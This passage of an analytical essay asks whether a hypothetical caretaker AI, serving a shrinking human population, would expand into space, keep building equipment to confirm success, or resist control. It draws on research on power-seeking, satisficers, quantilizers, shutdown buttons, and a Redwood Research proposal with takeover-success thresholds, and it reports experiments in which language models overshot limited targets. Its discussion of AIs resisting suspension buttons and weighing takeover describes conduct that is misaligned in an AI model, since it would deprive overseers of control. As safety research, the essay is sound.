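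Under a further theorem, an agent that cares slightly about the region will still take its resources if the improvement elsewhere is greater than the most it could lose by changing the region. Suppose that each user would lose 0.02 of wellbeing if the caretaker's machines dismantled a planet they liked to look at. With a hundred users, the extra 9,000 units add 9 to total wellbeing and the lost view subtracts 2, so the caretaker dismantles the planet. When only ten users remain, they already have 90 units each, and another 9,000 would add just 0.1 to their total. The lost view would subtract 0.2, so it leaves the planet alone. A preference too weak to restrain the caretaker of a large population can restrain it later, because each person's gain from extra resources shrinks while their dislike of the damage does not.

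Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the model to argue against the idea that a powerful AI would ignore the Earth because space contains so much more energy. They point out that an agent will take both if it can benefit from both. By the same reasoning, a caretaker with plenty of energy at home would still take the asteroids if one more unit of energy would raise its score. The model also overstates how secure the caretaker would be, because its agent knows everything. A real caretaker might want resources to check that its users were well, or to guard them against dangers it couldn't foresee.

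### From "useful" to "will pursue"

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, thinks that arguments about instrumental convergence often treat three claims as one (*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, 2026). Goal Realization is the claim that resources or power would help agents with many different goals. Goal Pursuit is the claim that many agents would be likely to seek them. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit adds that they would do so to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Thorstad argues that evidence for the weaker claims doesn't establish the stronger ones.

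Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, similarly distinguishes what would be useful to have from what it is rational to pursue. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his aims, but he isn't going to try to become one, because he values the money less than the time it would take. An AI that wanted only to bring somebody a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to develop advanced technology first, because that would delay the milk.

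These examples are less reassuring about a caretaker. The milk AI has one task and a reason to hurry, while a caretaker with far more robots than patients can send some robots to the asteroids without making any patient wait. Gallow anticipates the reply that acquiring resources would have low costs for a superintelligence. He argues that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so assuming low costs means assuming something about the agent's desires. That is a good answer when nobody knows what the AI wants. But the five versions of the caretaker's goal are explicit, and none includes avoiding effort, wear on machines or the loss of an asteroid for its own sake, so sending a probe has a cost for this caretaker only if its users lose something by it.

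Gallow's main argument concerns an AI whose desires we know nothing about. He models this by randomly assigning how much the AI would like each possible outcome, favouring none in advance. The AI is then equally likely to prefer either of any two acts, but some biases appear when it chooses among three or more.

Gallow finds a bias towards acts that leave less to chance. He measures this by squaring the probabilities of an act's possible outcomes, adding them up and taking the square root. An act with a certain outcome scores 1, and one with four equally likely outcomes scores 0.5. Acts with higher scores are more likely to turn out best for a randomly chosen set of desires, but also worst. He also finds a bias towards choices that leave more choices for later and, in many decisions, one towards keeping one's present desires. He finds no general bias towards acquiring resources.

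A bias toward an act also doesn't make it likely. Gallow notes that people asked to name a number up to a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but very unlikely to say either. Keeping options open is also different from staying safe. If surviving a round of Russian roulette always brings another choice, while the safe option ends the game, his random agent is more likely to play.

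Thorstad raises a related difficulty for a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues. They showed that if an agent's rewards are shuffled among the possible states of the world, most of the shuffled versions favour moving to states that leave more options open. Being shut down leaves only one option, so most versions avoid it. Thorstad imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the agent does things like count sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most versions would tend to go there. An agent that saw those states as much alike wouldn't go there just because there were many of them, but then counting options doesn't tell us much about whether it would avoid shutdown in the original case either.

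The makers of a caretaker would choose its goal rather than draw it at random. Thorstad (2024) objects in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that the theorems assume almost nothing about the people who design AI systems, although their choices affect what the systems do. Knowing the goal can weaken or strengthen the case for expecting a caretaker to expand. A caretaker that only has to meet a minimum standard, and is sure of meeting it, has little reason to expand. One whose goal rewards every small improvement in wellbeing has the reason to expand that Gallow could not find in random desires.

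### How much power a satisfied agent wants

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends part of the convergence thesis. He treats a situation as a set of lotteries the agent can choose from, each of which gives a probability to every possible final outcome. The wider the set, the more power the agent has. He asks what an agent that maximises a randomly generated utility function would do, assuming only that the random process favours no outcome and rules out no function, and that the agent cares about something.

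If one situation offers every lottery that another offers, plus others, the agent is more likely to choose it. If the larger set extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, so that the agent could improve on any lottery in the smaller set whatever its goals, the agent is almost certain to choose the situation that offers more. Tarsney suggests that money, energy and computing power can expand an agent's options in this way, though he admits that treating them like this involves "quite a bit of idealization".

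A caretaker that is sure of success doesn't meet the condition for the stronger result. The lotteries over three outcomes form a triangle, in which each corner is the certainty of one outcome and each point inside is a mixture. More power can let an agent reach lotteries on every side of a point inside the triangle, but not on every side of a corner, because nothing lies beyond it. An agent that can already guarantee its favourite outcome is at a corner, so extra power can't improve its prospects. A caretaker that is 99.9 per cent sure of keeping all its users above the minimum standard is close to a corner but not at one, so it could still benefit from more power.

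Tarsney also proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of situations and still predict which one such agents are more likely to prefer. Which situation offers more useful power depends on the agent's goal. For example, suppose there are four possible outcomes. In the first situation, the agent can eliminate any one of them, leaving the other three with a probability of 1/3 each. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. An agent that is happy with every outcome except one disaster does better in the first situation, where its expected utility is 1 instead of 5/6. An agent that wants only one of the four outcomes does better in the second, where it has a 1/2 chance of getting it instead of 1/3.

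A minimum-standard caretaker in a rich and settled civilisation resembles the agent that tries only to avoid one disaster. Almost every future it can expect scores 1, so it would gain little from being able to bring about a rare, very good outcome. It would want the power to prevent the few futures in which a user falls below the standard. A caretaker with the average goal and the formula w = r / (1 + r) also has little left to gain, but it would gain from improvements as well as from safety.

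Tarsney thinks convergence predicts more about agents that could gain absolute or nearly absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Most maximisers would find such power tempting unless they already had very good prospects or getting it required large sacrifices. The caretaker already has very good prospects because it governs its whole civilisation. But it could gather more matter without giving any of that up, and even a very small gain is reason enough to do so if the downside is smaller.

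### What a competing value can restrain

Thorstad doubts that useful things are always worth pursuing, because agents usually care about more than one thing. Money would help him with many of his goals, he writes, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. A caretaker with a wellbeing goal has a competing value of this kind built in. If it could double its power supply by draining the lake where its users swim, it would have to weigh their loss against the extra electricity. The loss would usually be greater, especially once the population has fallen and power is plentiful.

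The engagement goal protects the lake less, since draining it might lead people to spend more hours in simulated worlds. The existing-users goal stops protecting the lake when the founding generation dies.

This restraint doesn't apply to an empty star system, because taking one apart harms no users unless they care about the place or need the machines elsewhere. Thorstad's argument is about whether AI systems would disempower humanity, and a caretaker could fill its solar system with power stations without disempowering anybody. Even if his argument succeeds completely, it leaves open how far a caretaker might expand.

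In an essay from the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Joe Carlsmith compares an AI's motives for and against seizing power in ways its makers didn't intend, when it has the chance. The comparison covers how satisfied the AI is with its best alternative, how much it wants what the power would bring, how much it dislikes the steps involved, and how badly it wants to avoid failing. An employee deciding whether to steal $10 million similarly has to consider her present job, what the money would be worth if she were on the run, her dislike of lying, and the risk of prison.

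A caretaker that sends machines to an uninhabited system faces almost none of these deterrents. It doesn't have to deceive or hurt anyone, and if the mission fails, it keeps its present position and loses only the material it sent. Its satisfaction would hold it back only if expansion put that satisfaction at risk. Carlsmith notes that if an AI could take over the world very easily and by many routes, even a slight benefit might be enough to make it do so. Taking unclaimed matter would be easier still. Carlsmith also requires that an AI's concerns extend far enough into the future for it to gain power and use it, which would rule out long missions for a caretaker whose goal expired each midnight.

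An AI might also hold back because it understood what its makers meant. Thorstad reports asking GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused on moral grounds. This is weak evidence about a superintelligence, because the model was only answering a question and had no way to carry out such a plan. Thorstad argues that we can't assume a highly intelligent system would follow an instruction to the letter and ignore everything else people care about.

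If a caretaker understood its instructions in this way, it might conclude that people who asked for care hadn't asked it to dismantle planets. That conclusion would restrain it in empty space as well as at home. But it would then be acting on a wish that it take no more than its users need, and none of the five goals contains that wish. Makers who wanted this could add it to the goal. Even a very small penalty for each unit taken beyond what care requires would break the ties in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's first theorem in favour of leaving a region alone. Where extra resources still improved users' lives, the penalty would have to outweigh that improvement, which becomes easier as the population shrinks.

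## Would a caretaker that has met its goal keep going to make sure?

A caretaker with the minimum-standard goal would have no use for more resources if it were certain that every user was above the standard, but it could never be quite certain. A user might hide their misery, an implant might report pleasure that nobody feels, or someone might be living in a district that the caretaker's records list as empty. If more sensors, computers and repair robots would make such failures slightly less likely, a maximiser has a reason to build them.

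### Doubts that never reach zero

Bostrom gave the best-known version of this argument in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He imagined an AI whose only goal is to make exactly one million paperclips. After making the millionth, the AI can't rule out that it miscounted or that its memory of making the paperclips is false. Counting again slightly reduces the probability of such a mistake. If the AI has nothing else to do with its resources, counting again has a higher expected utility than stopping, and so does building more equipment to count with. Bostrom calls this outcome infrastructure profusion, in which an AI turns most of the available resources into infrastructure for some goal, at humanity's expense. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading group's guide to this part of the book, gives a version with only ten paperclips. The smaller target doesn't help, because the AI still can't be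 certain it has met it.

Soares (2017), in *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, makes the same point with the enchanted broom and its cauldron. Because the broom maximises the expected value of its score, it will not stop when it is 99.9 per cent sure that the cauldron is full, but will use any spare resources to become surer. It might pour more water in case there is a leak or "full" means slightly above the brim. Soares adds that a system with a limited overall goal may contain parts with open-ended ones, such as a component that keeps trying to improve its memory use.

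In *Can the AI be satisfied*, on the *If Anyone Builds It* website, Yudkowsky and Soares consider an AI that wants only to paint one particular car red. It could still spend energy making extra sure that the car was red. They conclude that a single goal is enough to make an AI use up the universe's resources if it is never certain that it has achieved that goal.

Checking on a user helps only if the caretaker can fix the problems it finds, a condition these examples leave out. A caretaker that is 99.9 per cent confident that it has met its goal can't expect a check alone to raise that confidence on average, because the check will probably reassure it but might reveal a failure. An AI that discovers a missing paperclip can make another, and a caretaker that discovers an illness can treat it.

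Extra equipment helps less if the caretaker is wrong about what wellbeing is. Suppose it judges wellbeing by a brain signal that stays high in some miserable users. A million more scanners measuring that signal would give the same misleading reading. The caretaker could fund different research instead, but ten times as much research might not remove nine-tenths of the doubt.

The argument is also weaker for the engagement goal than for the other four. Those four refer to wellbeing, which the caretaker has to infer. The engagement goal refers to measured hours, so the caretaker only has to doubt whether its clocks and records are accurate, which is easier to check.

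### How much checking is worth the trouble

Suppose the minimum-standard caretaker has a hundred users and is 99.9 per cent confident that all of them will be above the standard today. It uses one megawatt for checking on them and repairing what it finds. Assume that each tenfold increase in this equipment makes the remaining doubt ten times smaller. After k increases, the doubt is:

d(k) = 0.001 / 10ᵏ

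Each increase removes nine-tenths of the remaining doubt. Since a successful day scores 1, the gain in probability is also the gain in expected utility. The last column subtracts one millionth for each increase, perhaps because new machinery has a one-in-a-million chance of injuring somebody badly enough to push them below the standard.

| Tenfold increases | Power used for checking | Remaining doubt | Gain from the latest increase | Gain after the cost |
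|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 megawatt | 0.001 | – | – |
| 1 | 10 megawatts | 0.0001 | 0.0009 | 0.000899 |
| 2 | 100 megawatts | 0.00001 | 0.00009 | 0.000089 |
| 3 | 1 gigawatt | 0.000001 | 0.000009 | 0.000008 |
| 4 | 10 gigawatts | 0.0000001 | 0.0000009 | −0.0000001 |

If the increases take nothing away from the goal, the caretaker never stops making them. The twentieth would bring the power used by its checking equipment to about a quarter of the Sun's total output, to reduce a doubt that was already far below one in a billion billion. With the one-in-a-million loss, the caretaker stops after three increases.

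More generally, the caretaker expands as long as nine-tenths of its remaining doubt is greater than the risk the next increase poses to users, so it stops when its doubt is about as small as that risk. Any fixed risk ends the expansion eventually, but a very small one ends it late. If each increase carried a risk of 1 in 10²², the caretaker would stop after nineteen increases, when it was using between 2 and 3 per cent of the Sun's output. The outcome depends on whether the machinery can harm users at all, and machinery on an empty asteroid has few ways to do so.

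As the population shrinks, so does the chance that any user will fall below the standard. If each user independently has a 1 in 100,000 chance of doing so, the chance that at least one of a hundred does is about 0.001. For ten users it is about 0.0001, and for the last user it is 0.00001. With the same cost per increase, the caretaker stops after three increases for a hundred users, two for ten and one for the last user. A smaller population doesn't reduce the number of increases if the likely failures affect everyone at once, as a fault in the food supply would. It also makes no difference when resources are free, because a maximiser would keep checking on even one person for as long as it could gain anything from doing so.

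The formula probably exaggerates what later increases would achieve. Real systems have faults that extra copies don't remove, so the doubt might level off at, say, one in ten million. The caretaker would then gain almost nothing from building more of the same equipment. It could still try something new, and a maximiser with free resources would do that for even a slight chance of improvement.

### Whether a deadline would end the checking

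People rarely spend their lives confirming that they have finished a task, because checking takes time away from their other aims. A caretaker with spare robots would lose very little by checking.

One remedy is to limit the goal in time as well as in amount. Gallow's AI, which wants to deliver milk as soon as possible, would fetch the milk before building anything. But it could then turn the Earth into computers to check that it had delivered the milk, because it could still fetch another quart if it found a mistake. An order to deliver the milk within the next ten minutes avoids this problem, because once the time is up, the AI can no longer change whether it succeeded.

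Once the deadline passes, the AI has no reason to check because it can no longer repair anything, but the deadline doesn't restrain it before then. A caretaker that already controls its civilisation could redirect every robot in a city within ten minutes, although it could not bring metal back from an asteroid in that time.

Care is a recurring task, so a single deadline doesn't suit it, but recurring goals may avoid the problem in another way. An AI that has to make exactly ten million paperclips every year could become slightly surer of this year's total by turning the whole planet into counting equipment. But that might set off a geological disaster or provoke people into resisting, and either could stop production the following year. Each of these dangers seems more likely than a miscount that thousands of recounts have missed, so the AI would do better to leave the planet alone.

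A caretaker in secure control faces less danger, since its users are unlikely to resist and mining an asteroid won't cause earthquakes at home. But self-copying machines might copy a fault, or a large new system might interfere with an old one that worked. Whether these dangers are enough to stop the caretaker depends on how long the benefit of checking lasts.

Suppose each year in which every user stays above the standard scores 1, and the caretaker expects to serve users for another 1,000 years. It is considering new equipment that would raise its chance of success in a given year by 0.0000009, but building it carries a one-in-a-billion chance of destroying the caretaker and everyone in its care. The expected loss is 1,000 years multiplied by one in a billion, or 0.000001. If the equipment is useful only this year, the loss is slightly greater than the gain, so the caretaker doesn't build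 it. If the equipment gives the same improvement every year, the total gain is 0.0009, or 900 times the loss.

Recounting a finished batch of paperclips helps for at most one year, while a network of medical sensors could protect users for centuries. The argument from recurring goals is therefore weaker for a caretaker than for a paperclip factory, unless the caretaker's equipment wears out quickly or expansion is more dangerous than in this example.

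Developers could instead train an AI to plan only a short way ahead. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes training that ignores outcomes beyond a set time horizon, which gives the system no incentive to learn elaborate long-term schemes. In experiments by Farquhar and colleagues, combining this method with feedback on whether an overseer approved of each step could prevent language-model agents from learning to cheat over several steps.

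An AI that considers only today's approval can still act with foresight if its overseer thinks ahead. A doctor, for example, might approve of a vaccination today because of what it will prevent in ten years. This would answer the objection that a caretaker whose goal covers only today has no reason to care about tomorrow. But the only people left to judge the caretaker's work are users who spend most of their time in simulated worlds.

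### Whether a satisficer would stay satisfied

A maximiser with a capped goal keeps looking for a plan more likely to succeed, but a satisficer that requires a 0.95 chance of success can accept any plan with at least that chance. The word "satisfice" comes from the economist Herbert Simon, who observed that people tend to settle for a good enough answer and move on to the next problem.

A satisficer, which accepts any option that is good enough, can be reckless. Suppose one with the total goal requires an expected score of 90, which its hundred users give it now. It considers a scheme with a 1 per cent chance of producing 11,000 users who each score 0.9 and a 99 per cent chance of killing everyone. The expected total is 99, so the scheme is acceptable. A maximiser whose daily score was capped at 90 would value the scheme at only 0.9 (1 per cent of 90) and reject it. Capping the score and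 setting a level at which to stop searching therefore protect users from different mistakes.

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI safety, argued in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) that a satisficer able to rewrite itself might not remain one. His argument compares what the two kinds of agent would achieve with the same utility function U:

E(U, if a maximiser of U exists) ≥ E(U, if a satisficer of U exists)

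A maximiser can expect at least as much utility as a satisficer, because it always picks the option with the highest expected utility, while a satisficer sometimes picks a worse one. This may not hold if other agents would punish it for being a maximiser. A satisficer with a difficult task might find that the easiest way to reach its required level of utility is to turn itself into a maximiser.

Armstrong cited a commenter's example about Sally, a satisficer who wants an expected nine paperclips. She enters a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, she is offered nine, and gets ten if she refuses them. A satisficer who wins the toss will accept the nine, so Sally's expected total is only 8.5. A maximiser would refuse them, for an expected total of nine. Sally can reach nine only by rewriting herself before the toss to refuse the offer.

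This example works only if Sally decides one step at a time. If she could commit to a whole strategy at the start, she could plan to refuse the first prize and remain a satisficer. She would behave like a maximiser in this game, but in easier games, where several strategies were good enough, she could still choose among them in her usual way. She also has no need to rewrite herself when she already expects to reach her level.

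A caretaker in a comfortable civilisation will usually be in that position. But if an epidemic pushed its chance of success below 0.95, the caretaker might make itself a maximiser to deal with the emergency. After the epidemic, the maximiser would have no reason to change back, because it would expect a satisficer to do worse. If such an episode had a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, the probability of at least one in a thousand years would be about 63 per cent. A caretaker that could not edit its own program might instead build a separate maximising machine, which might keep running after the emergency.

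Armstrong thought that only "exceedingly well programmed criteria" could rule out every version of this move. A rule that requires the AI to stay satisfied can also make it do too little. In the discussion of his argument, someone suggested that a satisficer must never let its expected utility fall below the required level. Someone replied that it would then blind itself or switch itself off as soon as it reached that level, so that no later evidence could lower its expected utility. A caretaker with this rule would stop checking on its users once they all seemed well.

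Armstrong later considered agents that aim to keep their expected utility within a range, so that exceeding the range also counts as failure. Suppose the range is 0.8 to 0.95. A caretaker could devise a plan with a 0.9999 chance of success, carry it out with probability 0.9, and otherwise do something useless. Its expected utility would be about 0.9, within the range, but it might still have taken over a solar system for the sake of the plan. Armstrong conceded that this agent was not really an improvement on the satisficer. He also expected it to be unstable and to quickly rewrite itself into something else.

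Makers could, for instance, tell a satisficer to choose the acceptable plan that uses the fewest resources. This would remove the reason to expand for the sake of certainty, but the caretaker would then accept as much risk of failure as the makers allowed. With a required success rate of 0.95 per day, somebody would fall below the standard about once every twenty days. Raising the rate to 0.9999 would reduce this to about once in 27 years. The makers would have to decide how many failures to accept.

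### Choosing among ordinary plans

Jessica Taylor proposed a more precise kind of satisficer, which she called a quantilizer, while she was at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety research group. According to the institute's summary of her paper, a quantilizer starts with a distribution of possible actions, which might reflect how likely a person would be to take each one. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction. A 0.1-quantilizer picks from the best 10 per cent.

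*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it. A random pick is very likely to be safe, even if nobody knows which apple is rotten. But an agent that picks the apple with the highest score on a flawed test might choose the rotten one.

Taylor's method limits the expected harm. If a person would take action a with probability γ(a), a quantilizer that keeps the top fraction q takes it with probability at most:

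γ(a) / q

The expected harm from a q-quantilizer is at most 1/q times that of choosing an action from the original distribution. For a 0.1-quantilizer, the limit is ten times. If human caretakers would start dismantling a planet on one day in a million, it would do so on at most one day in 100,000.

The bound is much less reassuring for a thousand years of decisions than for a single one. If the daily probability were 1 in 100,000, the probability of at least one such decision in a thousand years would be about 97 per cent. Taylor recognised that ordinary quantilizers do badly when they act repeatedly. A caretaker could choose a single plan for the whole thousand years, so that the bound applied only once. But nobody knows which thousand-year plans a sensible human caretaker would be likely to choose, and *Embedded Agency* also raises the question of where a trustworthy distribution would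 come from.

Armstrong's argument doesn't apply as readily to quantilizers. Building a maximiser may help an AI reach a required level of utility, but it isn't necessarily a good way to pick a typical action from the top 10 per cent. If people would almost never hand their decisions to a maximiser, a quantilizer rarely will either.

The method also makes an AI less capable. Picking from the top 1 per cent is roughly like taking the best of a hundred plans that ordinary people might suggest, and a new disease might need a better plan than any of those. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* considers limits on how hard an AI optimises and rejects them because they weaken its planning in every situation. That is a serious objection for a company whose customers can switch to a competitor. A caretaker with ample supplies could accept weaker plans on most days, but not during an epidemic,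 when its users would most need good ones.

Alexander Turner and Prasad Tadepalli's *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raises a different doubt about agents that don't maximise. It extends the earlier theorem that most versions of a reward function favour keeping options open. The paper shows that this also holds for agents that aren't maximisers, as long as their way of deciding is retargetable, which means that changing an agent's goal can redirect it from one group of outcomes to another.

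They illustrate this with the video game *Pac-Man*. The player can die to a nearby ghost at once, or survive and finish with either a cherry or an apple. Each utility function that ranks death highest yields two that favour survival, one by swapping death's value with the cherry's and the other by swapping it with the apple's. Their appendix extends the result to satisficers. For example, the three endings could be worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order, with a satisficer picking at random between the two worth at least 5. In four of the six possible orders, the satisficer is equally likely to die or survive, and in the other two it is certain to survive. Turner's dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), includes quantilizers among the retargetable agents.

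The theorem shows that settling for enough doesn't by itself make an agent indifferent to survival or power. But it gives little information about any particular caretaker. An agent that picked an ending at random would also survive two times out of three, because two of the three endings involve survival. Taylor's bound still applies. If ordinary people almost never seize a planet, a quantilizer that imitates them will rarely do so, however many outcomes the planet would make possible.

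The result also doesn't cover rules that no change of goal can redirect, such as one that always picks the same action. A fixed instruction to stop expanding once the caretaker met the standard might be such a rule. Turner and Tadepalli suspect that useful AI systems will become easier to redirect, because people want to use them for many tasks. A caretaker has only one task, so its makers could give up some of that flexibility.

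### Restraining a caretaker from outside

Makers who didn't trust the AI to stop by itself might add a button to suspend it. Soares explains that this is difficult because an AI that maximises its score will resist the button if it expects a lower score after suspension, and has a reason to get somebody to press it if suspension gives a higher score. He wanted a design that let an operator switch the AI between working and being suspended, gave the AI no incentive to influence the choice, and led it to preserve the operator's ability to choose.

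In 2017, Soares knew of no design with all three properties. One attempt gave the AI the same expected utility whether or not the button was pressed. The AI then had no reason to press the button or to protect it, and would accept a software update that deleted all reference to the button. A button would also be of limited use to a dying civilisation, because somebody would have to notice that the caretaker was expanding, object to it and know how to use the button.

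Redwood Research proposes instead to reward an AI by fully satisfying the preferences that take few resources to meet. The proposal concerns near-future AI systems whose training has given them unintended wants, such as a wish for high scores. Developers would find out what an AI wants by asking it and by offering it choices between guaranteed rewards and gambles. They would then give it nearly everything it wanted that took few resources to provide, as long as they didn't catch it undermining their control. For example, it might receive the maximum reward for every task, plus a small bonus for good work.

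An AI whose wants could all be met with few resources would then have little to gain by seizing power. In Redwood Research's example, it would attempt a takeover only if its chance of success were greater than about 0.99 times its confidence that the developers would keep their promise. If it were 90 per cent confident that they would, it would need a chance of success above about 89 per cent.

Redwood Research doesn't expect this to work at every level of AI ability. It fails if the AI also has ambitious wants, doesn't believe the developers, or is so powerful that it is nearly certain to succeed. Paying an AI in advance might also make it lazy, and training it to work hard again might make it harder to satisfy. Finding out what the AI wants is another obstacle. In a test with two attempts, Claude Opus 4.6 generally denied having such preferences. It accepted a charitable donation as payment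 in one attempt and declined to choose in the other.

The proposal isn't suited to a caretaker in control of its civilisation, because nobody can withhold anything from it. A caretaker may also be unsure whether its goal has been met, even when the goal takes few resources to achieve. If it wanted only a perfect score in a log, it could write the score itself using almost no resources, but a maximiser would then have a reason to make backup copies and check them for errors.

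### Language models with limited targets

The arguments so far concern agents that follow their goals exactly, but experiments with language models suggest that an AI may also fail to follow a limited goal it appeared to understand. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini in simple simulations of 100 steps, with ten runs of each. The central tests involved homeostasis, the process by which a living body keeps quantities such as temperature within a healthy range. In these tests, too much is as bad as too little.

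In the simplest version, each model had to keep one quantity near a target of 100. At each step it decided how much to consume, and a random change then moved the quantity up or down. Consuming could only raise the quantity, so when it was too high, the model had to consume nothing and wait. The model saw the current level and received a reward that fell as the quantity moved outside an acceptable range. Both models mostly succeeded.

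When they had two independent quantities to control, both models sometimes kept raising one far above its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept both quantities close to 100 for about forty steps, then began to overconsume the second, which ended 227 above its target. In another, its consumption of the second quantity rose from 15 units to 20, then 25, and reached 325 by the end. That quantity finished 10,978 above its target, while the first finished 3 above. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta also report in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes* that models that went wrong usually didn't recover, although some runs succeeded to the end.

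In another test, the models divided ten units per step between two goals. Each goal had diminishing returns, so the best approach was to keep the two totals balanced. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku did this at first, then put everything into one goal and finished with totals of 1,076 and 154. An explicit hint about balancing improved the results but didn't prevent every failure.

Unlike the paperclip AI, the models had nothing to gain by making sure, because they could read both levels directly. Each extra unit of consumption also lowered their reward. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest several explanations. The models may have continued the pattern of their own recent answers, which would fit the sequence 15, 20, 25. Their training may also have encouraged them to maximise one thing when uncertain. The tests don't show which explanation is right.

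They also don't show how common the problem is. Pihlakas and Kuriakose chose their published examples to illustrate failures and report no overall failure rates, and both models are small and old by 2026 standards. Still, the results somewhat support Yudkowsky and Soares's prediction that restraint is hard to train reliably. Many of the runs went wrong only after a period of good behaviour, so a short test would have missed the failures. A caretaker would have to keep many quantities within limits for centuries.

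A two-sided goal like this would at least give a caretaker a reason not to overfeed or endlessly stimulate its users. But the caretaker could still be unsure whether everyone was within the healthy range, so a maximiser could still have a reason to acquire more equipment for checking. With fewer users there would be fewer quantities to control, and the models did best with only one quantity.

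## Would protecting users from distant dangers lead it into space?

A caretaker AI with healthy users, reliable sensors and ample supplies could still lose all its users to an asteroid. Some threats would come from outside its civilisation, and a few from other stars. If guarding against them requires machines in space, the AI has a reason to expand even when its users need nothing more at home.

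### Dangers from outside

The available figures are for the Earth. According to *A census of OB stars within 1 kpc* (2025), a survey of hot, massive stars near the Sun, there have been five mass extinctions in the last 500 million years, or about one per 100 million years. Most scientists blame an asteroid for the latest, which killed off the dinosaurs 66 million years ago. The survey also estimates that a massive star explodes as a supernova within 65 light-years of the Earth about 2.5 times per billion years, which is close enough to destroy the ozone layer. That rate fits the suggestion that supernovae caused one or two of the five extinctions, but it doesn't show that they caused any.

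Astronomers can assess the near-term danger from supernovae by checking individual stars. *Unveiling the Milky Way with a Gaia DR3 census of OB-type stars* (2026) found six stars that could become supernovae within about 400 light-years, a generous estimate of how close a supernova must be to harm life on Earth. None is likely to explode in the next five million years.

The Sun is a slower threat. It brightens by roughly a tenth every billion years, which should make the Earth too hot for oceans in about a billion years.

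A list like this may leave something out. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, avoided this problem by estimating the risk from how long humans have already survived. If the chance of extinction per year is μ, the chance of lasting t years is e^(−μt). *Homo sapiens* has lasted at least 200,000 years. At a rate of 1 in 14,000 per year, the chance of surviving that long would be about one in a million, so the true rate is almost certainly lower. They think it is probably below 1 in 87,000, or below 1 in 870,000 if we count the two-million-year record of the whole genus *Homo*.

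Only survivors can look back on their record, which might make the past seem safer than it was. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested several models of this effect. In the simplest, the effect raises the 1-in-14,000 limit by a factor of only about 1.2. The limit would not hold if a species needed a long and almost exactly fixed time to become able to study its own past, but the researchers find that implausible.

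These figures may not apply to a caretaker's users. *Extinction of the human species* points out that to cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to kill almost everyone across the many environments where humans live. A few hundred people in one city don't have that protection, although their caretaker could divert asteroids.

The table assumes ten million users whose number halves every 45.5 years, as in Dougan's main projection. The last user dies after about 1,060 years.

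| Danger | Rough rate or date | Chance within 1,060 years |
|---|---|---|
| Impact that causes a mass extinction | One attributed case in 500 million years | About 1 in 470,000 |
| Mass extinction from any natural cause | 1 in 100 million per year | About 1 in 94,000 |
| Supernova within 65 light-years | 1 in 400 million per year | Close to zero, as no known candidate is about to explode |
| Brightening Sun | About a billion years from now | None |
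| Human extinction from any natural cause | Probably below 1 in 870,000 per year | Probably below 1 in 820 |
| Attack by another civilisation or its machines | Unknown | Unknown |

The Earth's four and a half billion years without an obvious invasion are weaker evidence of safety than they seem, because people could not have evolved on a planet that somebody else had already dismantled.

### Defending something for ever

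Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI that wants to defend even one thing until the end of time has a use for all the matter it can reach. In their example, an AI that wants a particular car to be red would build defences around it so that nobody could ever paint it blue. Aliens might arrive millions of years from now, and the AI would have a better chance of holding them off if it had spent those years gathering matter and building weapons.

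This argument depends on aliens, because protecting users from the other dangers takes a limited amount of equipment. A caretaker needs telescopes and some rockets to find and divert asteroids. If the ozone layer failed, it could keep its users indoors, which would hardly trouble people who live in simulated worlds. It has hundreds of millions of years to build a sunshade. But the defence it needs against an alien rival depends on the rival's resources, which it can't know in advance.

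The argument also depends on the caretaker's users lasting, but if their population declines as assumed, they will be gone in about 1,060 years. Since nothing travels faster than light, only an attacker already within 1,060 light-years could reach them before then.

Outposts have an even shorter useful range. A machine that leaves today needs at least r years to reach a star r light-years away, and an attacker it stops there would have needed at least another r years to reach the users. The outpost can protect someone only if 2r is less than 1,060, so it must be within 530 light-years. This limit shrinks by half a light-year every year.

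*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* counts about 10,000 target systems within 100 light-years. At the same density, a sphere with a radius of 530 light-years would still contain about 1.5 million. A maximiser with nothing to lose might want to fortify them all. But it would have no reason to fortify the rest of the galaxy unless its users were going to live much longer.

### How much a danger matters to a shrinking population

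A simple model shows how much protection is worth. Suppose n users decline at a rate d per year, and a disaster that would kill all of them has a hazard rate h. The expected number alive after t years is n × e^(−(d+h)t). Adding this up over all future years gives the expected number of user-years, each of which is one year of one user's life:

n / (d + h)

If births balance deaths, d is zero and the total is n/h, so halving the hazard doubles the total. For ten million users whose only hazard was 1 in 100 million per year, the expected total would be a million billion user-years. Halving that hazard would add another million billion, which would give the AI caring for them a strong reason to look for distant dangers.

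If the population halves every 45.5 years, d is about 0.0152, and ten million users can expect only about 656 million user-years. Removing the same hazard adds about 430 user-years, or 23 minutes per user. The decline removes people 1.5 million times faster than the hazard does, so slowing the decline by 1 per cent would add 6.6 million user-years. Once a hundred users are left, removing the hazard adds a day and a half in total, shared among all of them.

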